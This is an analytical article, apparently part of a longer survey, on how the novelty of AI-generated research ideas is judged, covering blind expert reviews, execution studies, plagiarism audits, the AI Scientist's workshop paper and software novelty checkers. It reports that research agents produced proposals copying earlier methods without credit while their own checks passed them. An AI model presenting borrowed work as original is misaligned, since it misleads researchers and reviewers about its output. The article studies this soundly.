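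Seventy-nine reviewers, 24 of whom had also written proposals, then rated the ideas from 1 to 10 without knowing their source. In total, the study had 104 participants, including the proposal writers, and 298 reviews. The AI's proposals averaged 5.64 for novelty and the human ones 4.84, a statistically significant difference. The result held when Si's team averaged the reviews of each idea and when they compared each reviewer's ratings of AI ideas with the same reviewer's ratings of human ones. The AI's ideas scored slightly lower on feasibility, 6.34 against 6.61, and slightly higher overall, 4.85 against 4.68, but chance could easily explain both differences.

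The novelty gap is real but modest. Individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.8, so if they followed a bell curve, a random review of an AI idea would give a higher score than a random review of a human idea about 62% of the time. The agent's proposals were also longer, averaging 1,186 words against 902 for the human proposals, and reviewers may have taken length for thoroughness.

Reviewers agreed with one another even less than they do at conferences. Si and colleagues used half of the reviewers' scores to pick out the top and bottom quarters of the ideas, then checked whether the other half's scores sorted them the same way. The two halves agreed 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% by chance and 66.0% for NeurIPS reviewers in 2021. Such low agreement makes the score of any single idea nearly useless, though it affects an average over 49 ideas less.

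### One idea against the best of many

The usual objection to this result is that the people and the agent followed different procedures. Each person submitted one idea. The agent wrote 4,000 short "seed" ideas per topic, discarded near-duplicates, and sent reviewers only the winners of a tournament in which a language model compared the remaining proposals in pairs.

Thirty-seven of the 49 researchers thought of their idea on the spot, and on average they placed it in about the top 43% of the ideas they had worked on before. The study therefore compared the agent's top-ranked ideas with ideas that were close to typical for the researchers.

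A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Only about 200 of each topic's 4,000 seeds were distinct, which makes about 1,400 ideas in all, and the 49 winners were the top 3.5% of them. Suppose the whole pool was exactly as novel as the human ideas on average, and just as varied. Picking the top 3.5% then raises the average novelty rating by

gain = r × i × σ.

Here r is the correlation between the agent's ranking and the experts' novelty ratings, σ is the standard deviation of the ratings (1.26 for the human proposals), and i is how far the top 3.5% of a bell curve lies above its mean on average, about 2.2 standard deviations. The gain is therefore about 2.8 × r. The gap was 0.76 after averaging the reviews of each idea, so a ranking with r = 0.27 would explain all of it.

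The agent's ranking was probably weaker than that. With r = 0.27, it should distinguish the reviewers' top quarter of ideas from their bottom quarter about 64% of the time, but it did so 53.3% of the time. Most of the ideas in that test were AI ideas that the tournament or the first author had already selected. These are probably harder to tell apart than a random batch, so selection may explain some or most of the gap. Adding a random sample of unselected ideas to the blind review would have shown how much. The test also does not isolate novelty.

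Whether the comparison was unfair depends on what someone wants to learn from it. The chemist sees only the compounds her agent reports, so she can reasonably judge it by its selected output. Someone who wants to know whether the agent's ideas are typically more original than a person's needs the same amount of selection on both sides. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?*, interpret the study as a comparison of two whole processes, each with its own way of generating and selecting ideas, and recommend that such studies report how much generation and selection took place.

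The hand-picked set scored highest of the three on novelty, at 5.81, and was the only one that clearly beat the human proposals overall. But the first author chose its proposals, and only 17 of the 49 were also in the agent's own selection. Part of the set's quality therefore came from a person's judgement, so its score does not reflect the AI's work alone.

### What happened when people carried out the ideas

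A proposal can look new and exciting because nobody has tried it yet. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested this in *The Ideation-Execution Gap* by having 43 experienced researchers turn proposals from the earlier study, 19 written by people and 24 by the AI agent, into finished projects. Each researcher named preferred topics and received a random idea from one of them, without knowing its source. The researchers had three months, spent 103 hours on average, and submitted code and a short paper. They could adjust experimental details, such as the dataset, but not the proposed method. Another 58 experts then reviewed the projects blind.

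The table gives the average ratings of the same ideas before and after someone carried them out, on a scale of 1 to 10.

| Rating | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

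The AI's ideas dropped significantly more than the human ideas on all four ratings and finished lower on all four, but it is less certain that they ended up worse. If each project counts once, none of the final differences is statistically significant. If each of the 181 reviews counts separately, the human ideas score significantly higher on everything in the table except novelty. Counting each project once seems right, because several reviews of one project are not independent evidence. The experiment shows that the AI's early lead disappeared, but not that the human ideas moved ahead.

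Reviewers in the 2024 study apparently paid little attention to whether a proposed idea would work in practice. Their overall scores correlated strongly with novelty (0.73) and hardly at all with feasibility (0.10). One AI proposal, "Sociolinguistic Role-Play Prompting", impressed them partly because it called for recruiting native speakers of many languages to judge the results. The researcher who carried it out used a language model as the judge instead, to save time and money, and a later reviewer criticized that choice. Researchers replaced the planned human judges in this way for six AI ideas and no human ideas. Excluding those six did not change the main result.

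The fall in novelty is harder to explain than the fall in effectiveness, because running an experiment does not change the earlier work that reviewers compare an idea with. A complete paper may have made overlaps easier to spot, since reviewers spent an average of 52 minutes on each project, compared with 32 on each proposal. Disappointing results may have lowered every rating, including novelty, much as ICLR reviewers' novelty ratings went along with their accept and reject decisions. Or other people may have published similar prompting methods in the months between the two reviews, which would have given reviewers more earlier work to compare with. The ratings aren't enough to distinguish these explanations, but asking each reviewer to name the closest earlier paper might have helped.

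Selection may also have contributed. The agent's tournament favoured proposals that read well to a language model. If the same surface features swayed both that model and the human reviewers, the winners would tend to be ideas that looked better than they were. Nobody has tested this, but it would fit the pattern in the table.

Both studies used a model that is now more than two years old, and all of their ideas were about prompting, a field where it is easy to recombine known tricks. The studies are best read as the first careful measurements of their kind. Their numbers are a poor guide to how a current agent would score, but the reasons for checking ideas after someone has carried them out still apply.

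### Looking for the original

Reviewers who rate novelty may not search hard for earlier versions of an idea, though in Si's 2024 study, 80 of the 298 reviews linked to existing papers to argue that a proposal was not new. Gupta and Pruthi (2025) made this search the whole task in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, asking 13 experts to assume that each of 50 AI-written research documents had copied something and to find out what. Each expert chose the three documents closest to their expertise out of five, and often spent over an hour on a single document.

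The experts scored how closely each document matched earlier work, giving a 4 to ideas that borrowed significantly from existing papers and a 5, the highest score, to ideas whose method matched an existing one step for step. Gupta and Pruthi then asked the source papers' authors whether they agreed. Confirmed cases made up 12 of the 50 documents (24%), and including the unconfirmed cases raised the share to 36%. Gupta and Pruthi report that a further 32% partly overlapped with earlier work and only a small fraction were completely original. None of the copied documents acknowledged its sources, and the agents' built-in plagiarism checks had not flagged them.

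Most of the documents came from the agent in Si's 2024 study, whose ideas expert reviewers had rated as more novel than human ones. The two findings are compatible because the experts received very different instructions. Experts asked how new an idea seems compare it with what they happen to remember, while experts asked where it came from search for its sources.

The paper's reviewers raised several objections, including that experts who presume copying will find it. Gupta and Pruthi answered them in a public exchange. They compared the task to hunting for software bugs, where assuming that a bug exists helps people find more of them, and anyone can check a bug once it is found. That is a good answer for the confirmed cases, although the source authors were not neutral judges, since people may be quick to see their own ideas in someone else's text.

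Another objection was that the agent reads papers before writing proposals, so some similarity to those papers is to be expected. Gupta and Pruthi replied that nearly all such systems read papers first, and that the agent was instructed not to copy or build on what it read.

The more serious objection was that the study had no human control group. Human researchers also reinvent things and leave out citations, and nobody knows what share of their proposals would fail the same search. As a substitute, Gupta and Pruthi had a language model search old peer reviews of human papers for complaints of copying. The rate ranged from 0.8% at one conference to 6.3% at another, with about 33 of 990 papers affected overall. This comparison is weak because those reviewers had not been told to look for copying, and Gupta and Pruthi's main argument is that reviewers miss it unless told to look. Si and colleagues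 had already collected 49 human proposals on the same seven topics. Mixing these into the experts' pile, with the same instructions, would have been a much better control.

The 24% also depends partly on how the study selected its documents. Before recruiting anyone, the first author examined ten showcase examples from earlier papers on AI-generated research and scored six of them 4 or higher. The total includes these ten documents, with scores adjusted after the source authors replied. If all six remained confirmed after those adjustments, the other 40 documents included six confirmed cases, or 15%. That is still a lot of copying, but 24% may overstate the rate for a typical document.

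The conference's area chair recommended the paper for a secondary volume, and one reviewer wanted a substantial revision first. But the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which runs the main NLP conferences, published it as a long paper at its main conference, where it won an award.

"Plagiarism" normally suggests that somebody passed off another person's idea as their own, and it is unclear whether an AI can do that. The experts did not need to settle this, because they could compare two documents and judge whether the methods matched step for step, regardless of what, if anything, the agent intended. On the separate question of responsibility, Northwestern University's *Policing Plagiarism of Ideas in Generative AI-Assisted Research Writing* (2026) reports a proposal to revise the definition of plagiarism so that people who use AI tools are responsible for avoiding it, since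 they may not notice when a tool has copied.

### An AI's paper at a workshop

Ratings of proposals leave out most of what a research agent now does. The best-known test of a complete AI-written paper involved the AI Scientist, a system from the Tokyo company Sakana AI and its university partners. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026, *Nature*) describes the system, which takes a broad topic in machine learning and carries out the whole project from idea to finished paper, dropping ideas that its literature search finds too close to existing work.

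With the organisers' permission, the team submitted three AI-generated papers to a workshop at ICLR in 2025. The reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions came from an AI, but not which. One of the three received scores of 6, 7 and 6, which put it in the top 45% of submissions and above the average acceptance threshold. The other two did not reach the threshold. The team had agreed in advance to withdraw all three, even if they were accepted, because the field had not yet decided whether to publish such papers. The organisers said they would very likely have accepted the highest-scoring paper. Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025) is more cautious, noting that the organisers skipped the final step of review, at which they could still have rejected the paper.

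The workshop accepted 70% of its submissions, while the main conference accepted 32%. If each of the three papers had had an independent 70% chance, there would have been a 97% chance of at least one acceptance, and the expected number would have been about two, slightly more than the one that was accepted. Jodi Schneider, an information scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, says in Scientific American's *An AI-authored paper just passed peer review. The scientific community isn’t ready* that a mediocre graduate student could get one paper in three accepted at such a venue.

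People also chose the three papers. Lu and colleagues report that they filtered the most promising outputs by hand at each stage and selected the final papers for fit with the workshop's topic, working code and correct formatting. In an earlier account, Sakana AI said these were the three papers its team thought were best, considering both diversity and quality. The difference matters because choosing for quality adds human scientific judgement to the result, which choosing for formatting mostly does not. The team argues that without the filtering the same papers would still have existed, along with others, at a greater total cost. That is true, but someone would then have had to find the good ones.

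The scores are weak evidence of novelty in particular. The workshop invited papers about ideas in deep learning that had not worked, and the successful paper reported that a new method for helping neural networks generalise had failed. A reviewer could reasonably give it a 6 for a useful warning without thinking that the idea was original. The team's own researchers judged that this paper met the workshop's standard but that none of the three met the main conference's. They list naive or underdeveloped ideas and inaccurate citations among the system's common failings. In one paper, the AI Scientist credited a well-known type of neural network to a 2016 work by Goodfellow instead of Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's 1997 paper.

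Critics have also called the project unoriginal. In Scientific American, Maria Liakata, who works on NLP at Queen Mary University of London, called the approach "agentic and without any real novelty". She was talking about how Lu's team had built the AI Scientist, not about whether the paper it wrote was new. Jeff Clune, a member of the team, told the magazine that some of the system's ideas seemed truly creative to him but that it struggled to carry them out, which is much the same pattern as in Si's experiments.

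Other companies have reported similar successes. Intology said that its system Zochi had a paper accepted for the main proceedings of ACL, a harder venue than a workshop, although people checked the results before submission and handled the correspondence with reviewers. The Autoscience Institute said that its system's papers were accepted at ICLR workshops before the AI Scientist's. According to Sakana AI, people wrote the related-work sections of the papers that a rival group sent to an ICLR track for short papers, and reviewers on average recommended rejecting the papers. The organisers accepted them anyway because they wanted the track to be inclusive, so acceptance can depend on the venue's aims as well as on the reviewers' opinions.

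### Tests of newer systems

Expert ratings of more recent systems are higher but rest on far fewer people. Saraogi, Singhee and Kumar (2026), in *Evaluating Novelty in AI-Generated Research Plans Using Multi-Workflow LLM Pipelines*, compared five ways of generating research plans. They asked six experts, in fields from climate science to manufacturing, to rate one anonymous plan from each on a scale of 0 to 5. The average novelty scores were:

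| System | Average novelty (0–5) |
|---|---|
| Google's Co-Scientist design, in which several agents debate | 4.17 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, given many abstracts at once | 4.17 |
| GPT Deep Research, which splits a problem into sub-questions | 3.83 |
| Sakana's evolutionary method | 3.50 |
| One model that criticises and revises its own draft | 2.17 |

An average of 4.17 out of 5 is high, and the large gap between the top and bottom rows suggests that an agent's way of working affects how new its ideas seem. The smaller gaps mean very little because each row averages only six ratings. The difference between 4.17 and 3.83 is two points in total, which could come from one expert rating differently on another day. In four of the five fields, each system's score comes from a single person.

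The study also had no human-written plans for comparison, so it doesn't show whether 4.17 is higher than a competent researcher would score. Saraogi and colleagues suggest that the high scores are evidence that these methods copy less, but they did not search for copied ideas. The agent in Si's study had also scored well on novelty before Gupta and Pruthi's experts checked for copying.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ResearchStudio-Idea*, used stronger models and 100 research problems drawn from leading ICLR papers, but the judges were language models. They gave GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, high marks for novelty and much lower marks for quality, a combination the team calls "novel-but-empty". The team says claims about whether conferences would accept its system's ideas still need a blind study with human reviewers.

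### What a reviewer's rating can establish

To find out whether her agent's catalyst proposals are as new as those of her human colleagues, the chemist could collect thirty from each, have the same software rewrite them all in one style and to one length, and ask experts to rate their novelty without knowing who wrote them. If the agent's proposals score higher on average, she has learned that chemists with those experts' knowledge at that date find them less familiar than her colleagues' proposals. This finding is about the proposals, and it would be the same whether or not the agent is conscious.

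To learn whether AI-written proposals are new, a researcher would have to ask some experts to assume that each proposal has a source and try to find it. She should also include human-written proposals, without saying which are which. The share of each group with a close match would measure novelty against the literature more directly than any rating, though experts can still miss sources they don't know.

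She also has to choose which of the agent's proposals to include. A random thirty would show what the agent typically produces, while the agent's own top thirty would show what a user would receive. If she picks the thirty herself, the result will reflect her judgment as well as the agent's. Testing both the random set and the agent's picks would require reviews of thirty more proposals, but it would show how much of the agent's score comes from picking its best proposals.

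Even a well-run blind review can miss repetition because it looks at proposals one at a time. The agent in Si's 2024 study produced only about 200 distinct ideas per topic, no matter how many it wrote. If a thousand chemists use the same agent, a panel that sees only one chemist's proposals may rate an idea as novel when the agent has already given it to hundreds of others. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) addresses this kind of question by comparing the range of ideas that models produce with the range in human papers.

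A high novelty rating is also a poor guide to whether the catalyst will work. Zhang and colleagues describe MLRC-Bench, a benchmark in which agents proposed and implemented new methods for seven machine-learning competitions. The methods' novelty ratings had effectively no correlation with their performance (−0.06). Zhang and colleagues note that this does not make the ratings wrong, since an original method can fail, but it does mean that the chemist has to test the compounds.

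Blind review of AI work may soon be hard to arrange outside experiments. Yanan Sui, the senior workshop chair for ICLR 2026, told Scientific American that the main conference does not allow papers written purely by AI and requires authors who use AI to state how. Honest authors will therefore disclose their use of AI, and the evidence on readers' beliefs suggests that the disclosure will affect their scores. Sakana AI asked whether reviewers should judge the science on its merits first. A conference could do this by collecting the disclosure with the paper and showing it to reviewers only after they submit their ratings.

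## Can software judge whether a research idea is new?

Expert panels can't keep up with an agent that can write thousands of ideas while a chemist reads ten, so most research agents use software to decide which ideas are new enough to pursue. Citation measures don't work here because unpublished ideas have no citations. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Enhancing Research Idea Generation through Combinatorial Innovation and Multi-Agent Iterative Search*, give this reason for scoring their system's ideas from the text alone. Like blind review, comparing texts gives the same result whether or not the author is conscious.

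### Measuring distance from the nearest paper

One common technique turns each text into a list of numbers called an embedding. A neural network produces the list, after training that gives similar lists to related texts, such as papers that cite each other, and different lists to unrelated ones. The similarity of two lists a and b, each with n numbers, is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (|a| × |b|),

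where |a| = √(a₁² + a₂² + … + aₙ²) is the length of a. The cosine is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The software finds the most similar earlier paper and calculates

novelty = 1 − cos(idea, most similar earlier paper).

Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but three are enough for an example. Suppose the reference set holds a paper about wrapping nickel particles in porous carbon, with the embedding (2, 2, 1), and a paper about enzymes, with the embedding (1, 2, −2). The chemist's agent proposes wrapping nickel in porous carbon, and its proposal has the embedding (2, 1, 2). All three vectors have length 3, so each similarity is a dot product divided by 9. The proposal's similarity is (4 + 2 + 2)/9 = 0.89 to the nickel paper and (2 + 2 − 4)/9 = 0 to the enzyme paper. Its novelty is 1 − 0.89 = 0.11, so the software correctly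 treats it as old.

If the agent describes the same catalyst in another field's vocabulary, as a metal phase confined in a graphitic sieve, the embedding might be (2, −1, 2). The similarity to the nickel paper would then fall to (4 − 2 + 2)/9 = 0.44, and the novelty score would rise to 0.56, although the chemistry is the same.

*Navigating Ideation Space* describes a similar case from a test. A proposal suggested handling conflicting evidence in question answering by "probabilistic opinion pooling", which weights the answers from several sources and combines them. Statisticians already had this technique and called it linear opinion pooling. The software's closest match for the method was a 2015 paper on a different technique, with a similarity of 0.635, and the proposal scored 9.79 for novelty. Experts had given it 5.67 out of 10. *Navigating Ideation Space* attributes this to the change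 of terminology, but the database held only papers from four areas of AI, so the classic statistics papers may not have been in it.

Liu and Zhai tested ten novelty measures without human ratings by changing the reference set and checking whether each paper's score moved the right way. When they added a copy or paraphrase of the paper itself, its distance from the nearest embedding fell almost every time, as it should. When they instead reworded a quarter of the paper's claims and scattered them over different papers in the set, the distance fell for only 66% of papers, because no single earlier paper closely resembled the one being scored. A related measure, based on how crowded the paper's neighbourhood is, moved the right way for 53%, little better than chance.

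The software that misjudged opinion pooling was meant to improve on measuring novelty as a single distance. A language model splits the idea into parts, and separate networks embed the parts about the problem, the method and the expected findings. The novelty score is 1 minus a weighted average of each part's similarity to its nearest match, with more weight on central steps. On 93 proposals from Si's 2024 study, this score had a Spearman correlation of 0.384 with the experts' novelty ratings. A Spearman correlation is 1 if two rankings agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated. Using an existing embedding network to compare whole texts reached 0.359, so splitting the ideas helped only slightly. GPT-5 Mini, which applied the experts' rubric, reached 0.385, and the larger GPT-5.2 reached 0.459.

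*Navigating Ideation Space* argues that such scores are close to the practical upper limit, because pairs of experts agree no better. That seems too generous, because the software's score is compared with an average of about two reviews per idea, which is more reliable than one review. If single reviews correlate at about 0.26, as the agreement figures suggest, a perfect measure of the experts' shared judgement would correlate with a two-review average at √(2 × 0.26/1.26), or about 0.64.

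### Retrieving papers and asking a model to compare them

A language model can also read the closest papers and explain what differs. Shahid, Radensky and colleagues (2025), in *Literature-Grounded Novelty Assessment of Scientific Ideas*, built a checker that works in three steps:

1. A language model turns the idea into search queries, and a search engine for scientific papers returns candidates. A second search uses the whole idea as its query, which can find papers that do not share its keywords.
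2. Embeddings cut the candidates to the 100 most similar. A language model then ranks these by whether they match the idea's purpose, mechanism, evaluation and field of application, and keeps ten.
3. A language model compares the idea with the ten papers, guided by 15 examples that experts have labelled, and answers "novel" or "not novel" with its reasons.

For the nickel catalyst, the purpose might be to make a reaction cheaper, the mechanism might be a porous carbon shell, and the evaluation might be measuring yield after a hundred hours. The checker counts an idea as novel if it differs from every retrieved paper in at least one of these, combines them in a new way, or applies them in a new field. This definition is so broad that testing a known catalyst for two hundred hours in a different reactor could qualify, though few chemists would call the idea new.

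On 32 test ideas, the checker matched the experts' label 81% of the time. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, and Cohen's kappa corrects for it:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Two raters who each guess "novel" for about half the ideas will agree on about half of them by chance. The checker's reported kappa of 0.59 implies a chance agreement of about 54%, since its observed agreement was 81% and (0.81 − 0.54)/(1 − 0.54) ≈ 0.59. The two experts who labelled the ideas had a kappa of 0.68 with each other, so the checker came fairly close to their level of agreement.

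The evidence is limited, though. With 32 ideas, an accuracy of 81% is compatible with a true rate between about 65% and 91%. The novelty prompt from Si's agent, used with the same model, got only one fewer idea right (78%). Shahid and colleagues acknowledge that the same two people wrote the examples and labelled the test ideas, and that one system generated many of both. Their checker may therefore have learned those two people's view of novelty rather than a more general one.

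The 32-idea test also gave every prompt the same ten papers, so it did not test the search. To test the search, Shahid and colleagues used 58 ideas known to be old. The full checker called 90% of them not novel. When they ranked papers by general relevance instead of by purpose, mechanism and evaluation, the figure fell to 14%, although about eight of the ten papers stayed the same. A checker that called every idea old would have scored 100% on this test, and Zhang and colleagues warn in their survey of benchmarks against reading the 90% as overall accuracy.

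### Similar reasons, different verdicts

A much larger test is RINoBench, which Schopf and Färber (2026) introduced in *Is this Idea Novel?*. It contains 1,381 research ideas from papers submitted to ICLR in 2022 and 2023, years when reviewers had to rate novelty. Schopf and Färber kept only papers whose reviewers differed by at most one point, and converted the average ratings to a scale from 1 (not novel) to 5 (highly novel). A language model condensed each paper into a short description of its idea. Each model being tested then received the description and the titles and abstracts of about 25 related papers, and had to score the idea's novelty and justify the score.

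Schopf and Färber evaluated the models' scores using macro-F1. For each of the five possible scores, F1 combines how often the model was right when it gave that score with how often it gave that score to ideas that deserved it. Macro-F1 averages the five results. GPT-5 did best of the seven models, with 17.2 out of 100, and no model correctly gave a 1.

Yet the models' reasons looked much like the experts'. GPT-5 covered about 90% of the reviewers' points about what was already known and 86% of their points about what was new. Length probably explains part of this overlap, because a model that lists many arguments will include most of the reviewers' arguments. Deciding how much each point matters is harder. Two people can agree that an idea reuses a known method in a new setting but disagree about whether it is novel or marginal.

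The models' errors averaged between 0.93 and 1.04 points. Schopf and Färber consider these errors relatively low, but they are all higher than the 0.86-point average error from giving every idea in the test set a 3 without reading it.

The experts' labels may also be partly to blame. The reviewers read whole papers, including the results, and their form asked about novelty and significance together. The models saw only a summary of the idea, so they could not have known that an experiment had impressed the reviewers. Liu and Zhai found a related problem in a judge called RAG-Novelty, in which a language model rates a paper after reading similar ones. Its scores correlated at 0.69 with ICLR reviewers' technical novelty ratings. When Liu and Zhai gave the judge another paper's related work, the correlation was still 0.68. Among accepted papers alone, the correlation disappeared. The judge had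 apparently been rating how good the title and abstract looked, which helps to predict reviewers' scores but does not require comparing the paper with earlier work.

### Verdicts that change with the prompt

A judge that disagreed with experts could still be useful if it were consistent. But Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (October 2026) reported in *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* that language models judge novelty inconsistently. They selected ICLR 2026 submissions with the highest and lowest ratings whose reviewers agreed on whether the work was original. They also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write ideas in a single pass with no literature search, and assumed that these were less novel than the top submissions. Six models from OpenAI and Anthropic then judged ideas one at a time or in pairs.

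Sternlicht and colleagues told the judge in one prompt that reviewers at a leading conference had found one of the two ideas novel and the other not. In another prompt, they left out the reviewers and asked only which idea was novel. For pairs containing an AI-written idea, leaving out the reviewers lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy by 52.6 percentage points, to below chance, and changed its verdict on 55.8% of pairs. Other changes had opposite effects on different judges. When the researchers removed a warning against trivial contributions and had the models judge human-written ideas one at a time, GPT-5.4's macro-F1 rose by 10 points and Claude Opus 4.6's fell by almost 7.

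The accuracy figures depend on the assumption about the AI-written ideas. A computer science professor who judged 30 pairs without knowing the sources agreed with the assumption every time, which is reassuring but a small check. The instability does not depend on the assumption, because a judge that picks different ideas from the same pair must be wrong at least once. The two prompts arguably pose different questions, since what reviewers call novel is not always new. That may explain some of the change, but hardly a reversal on more than half of the pairs. Rewriting all the ideas in one format did not remove the effect.

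Giving the judges related papers improved some of them and made others worse. One model initially rated a combination of two concepts as novel, as the reviewers had. After it was given one earlier paper on each concept, it labelled the idea a direct combination of existing ingredients and no longer rated it as novel. The specialised checkers did even worse. Shahid's checker and the AI Scientist's novelty check both scored 8 to 29 points below the cheapest plain prompt, which cost as little as one thirty-second as much.

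Developers often use software judges to show that a new idea generator beats an old one. Sternlicht and colleagues compared ideas from stronger and weaker models, and found that changing the judge's prompt flipped a quarter to a third of the verdicts on average. The stronger model's share of wins moved by up to 29 percentage points. A claim that one agent's ideas are more novel than another's therefore needs results from several reasonable prompts.

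### How research agents check their own ideas

Research agents' novelty checks differ in which earlier papers they draw on. Some search the literature, while others rely on what a model learned in training or only rank the agent's new ideas against one another. A second study from October 2026, *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues), compared seven of these checks.

Liu and colleagues started with recent machine-learning papers published after the judging model's training data ended, so the model could not have memorized them. They disguised each paper as a proposal in up to four ways, from a change of voice to a new theoretical starting point, which gave 380 proposals. Each check compared a proposal with at most 20 earlier papers and should have rejected it when the original paper was among them. They then removed the original, which made the proposal new relative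 to the remaining papers, so the check should have accepted it.

They also collected 400 AI-generated ideas that no paper in the reference set covered but that researchers later published, at least in part. Rejecting one of these counts as a false alarm. A language model matched the ideas to later papers, so the labels contain some errors.

The table shows what information each check normally uses and how well it performed. The last row is ClaimNov, which Liu and colleagues built themselves.

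| Check | What it normally consults | Disguised papers rejected (of 380) | Rejected after removing the original | Later-published ideas rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist, version 1 | Repeated literature searches | 380 | 91 | 51.8% |
| AI Scientist, version 2 | Literature searches while refining the idea | 362 | 117 | 39.2% |
| Chain-of-Ideas agent | Retrieved papers | 368 | 31 | 3.8% |
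| Filter from Si's agent | Retrieved papers, one at a time | 380 | 359 | 96.0% |
| AutoResearchClaw | Word overlap with retrieved papers | 85 | 0 | 0.0% |
| ResearchAgent | Mainly the model's own knowledge | 338 | 260 | 98.5% |
| ScholarEval | Eight closest papers | 0 | 0 | 0.0% |
| ClaimNov | Closest claims in earlier papers | 367 | 18 | 1.5% |

The filter from Si's agent caught every disguised proposal, but it also rejected 359 proposals whose source had been removed. It seems to reject almost anything close to a known topic. ScholarEval accepted everything, perhaps because Liu and colleagues had to choose its pass mark, as they also did for ResearchAgent and version 2 of the AI Scientist.

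These figures measure only how well the check compares papers, because the original was always among the few it was given. Gupta and Pruthi's experts found copied methods in documents from Si's agent that had passed the agent's own checks. The most likely reason is that the agent has to find the right paper among millions before it can compare anything.

ClaimNov splits a proposal into two or three contributions, matches each to similar claims in earlier papers, and rejects the proposal only if the matches cover it as a whole. Its lead over the Chain-of-Ideas check is not statistically clear on the data in the table, but it handled partly new work better. Liu and colleagues inserted one published contribution into each of 100 new ideas. ClaimNov accepted 91 of the resulting ideas, while Chain-of-Ideas accepted 76. However, ClaimNov identified the paper behind the borrowed contribution only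 25 times, which is still too few for a chemist who wants to know which part of her agent's proposal is old.

One October study found novelty judges unreliable and the other found two that worked well, but both can be right because they posed different questions. Liu and colleagues asked whether a particular short list of papers already covers an idea, while Sternlicht and colleagues asked whether an idea is original by the standards of a leading conference, with no fixed list or definite threshold. Software does better at the narrower task, which also matches the definition of novelty as difference from a stated body of earlier work.

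### Novel methods and effective methods

*MLRC-Bench* (Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues, 2025) found practically no correlation (−0.06) between how innovative OpenAI's o1 model judged research methods to be, on a scale from 1 to 5, and how well those methods performed. The benchmark measured performance on hidden test data, with the organisers' baseline at 0 and the best human entry at 100.

This does not show that o1's ratings were wrong, because a method's originality does not determine whether it works. GPT-4o's best method for predicting rainfall scored 47.5, probably because similar solutions were easy to find online. A perfect novelty judge would have given a method like that a low rating, which would have weakened the correlation. Random ratings would also give a correlation near zero, so the figure cannot distinguish a perfect judge from a useless one. There was also little success to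 predict, since the best agent closed on average only 9.3% of the gap between the baseline and the top human entry.

Testing the ratings themselves would require a separate check of novelty. For example, experts could search for the earlier method closest to each of the agents' methods, then compare o1's ratings with what they found.

### Can a judge trained on the same text be independent?

A second model is a useful check only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Language models learn from much the same papers and websites, and some agents use one model both to propose ideas and to judge them. Liu and colleagues list this dual use as a limitation of their audit, in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the disguised proposals and the new ideas and also judged them. Earlier research suggests models favour their own writing. If that happened here, the audit's false-alarm rates may be lower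 than the rates for ideas from other sources.

Gaps in knowledge that the agent and the judge share are a more serious problem than favouritism. Suppose an agent proposes 100 catalysts, 30 of which repeat old papers. A judge that recognises 80% of old ideas, and whose gaps are unrelated to the agent's, would miss about 6. But the agent has probably already dropped the old ideas it recognised, so these 30 are the ones it missed. If the judge learned from the same text and recognises only 20% of them, it would miss 24. It could still score 80% on a benchmark of ordinary papers, so the benchmark would not reveal the problem.

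Using another company's model helps only as far as its training text differs. A literature search helps more, since it can supply papers that neither model retained from training. But if a model writes the search queries, they may repeat the proposal's vocabulary and miss the older name for the idea, as may have happened with opinion pooling. The chemist could add queries of her own, or ask a colleague from a neighbouring field for the terms used there.

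She can also measure how independent the judge is of the agent. She would need a set of old ideas that the agent presented as new and that experts traced to their sources, such as the confirmed cases from Gupta and Pruthi's study. Without giving the judge any sources in the prompt, she would compare the share of these ideas it recognizes as old with the share it recognizes in a set of old ideas from other authors. If the share is much lower for the agent's ideas, the judge's approval adds little to the agent's own claim that an idea is new.

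## What does the way an AI reached a result show about its originality?

Software that compares a finished idea with earlier papers does not examine how the agent arrived at it. The record of the agent's search is separate evidence of originality. The best-known example is from March 2016, when AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, played the Go champion Lee Sedol. Some commentators took its 37th move in the second game for a mistake, but AlphaGo went on to win the game. DeepMind had trained one part of the program to predict the moves of strong human players, and that part estimated the chance of a human choosing move 37 at about 1 in 10,000.

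AlphaGo's estimate of how likely a human was to play Move 37 measures novelty against a clear reference set, the human games in its training data, and doesn't depend on whether AlphaGo experienced anything. But most legal moves in Go would also get a low probability, because they are bad moves that a strong player would almost never make. Move 37 impressed people because AlphaGo's search, which looks ahead at possible continuations, also rated it highly, and the move proved strong in the game. The program thus estimated novelty and value separately.

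Research agents rarely have a component that predicts what a human researcher would do. A language model assigns probabilities to text, but developers train it further after it has learned from human writing, so those probabilities no longer estimate what a person would write. Evidence about how an AI reached a mathematical result is therefore less clear-cut, and consists of the ideas and earlier results the proof uses, the text the model wrote as it worked, and the opinions of people who had tried the problem.

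### Points one unit apart

The most closely studied case is the unit distance problem, which Paul Erdős posed in 1946. The problem is to find the largest number of pairs that can be exactly one unit apart among n points in a plane. A row of points spaced one unit apart gives n − 1 such pairs. A square grid with the same spacing gives about 2n, because nearly every point has four neighbours and each pair involves two points.

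Erdős did better by using a longer distance in the same grid. Since 65 = 1² + 8² = 4² + 7², a grid point has 16 others at distance √65, counting the different signs and orders. That makes about 8n pairs, and shrinking the grid by a factor of √65 turns them into unit distances.

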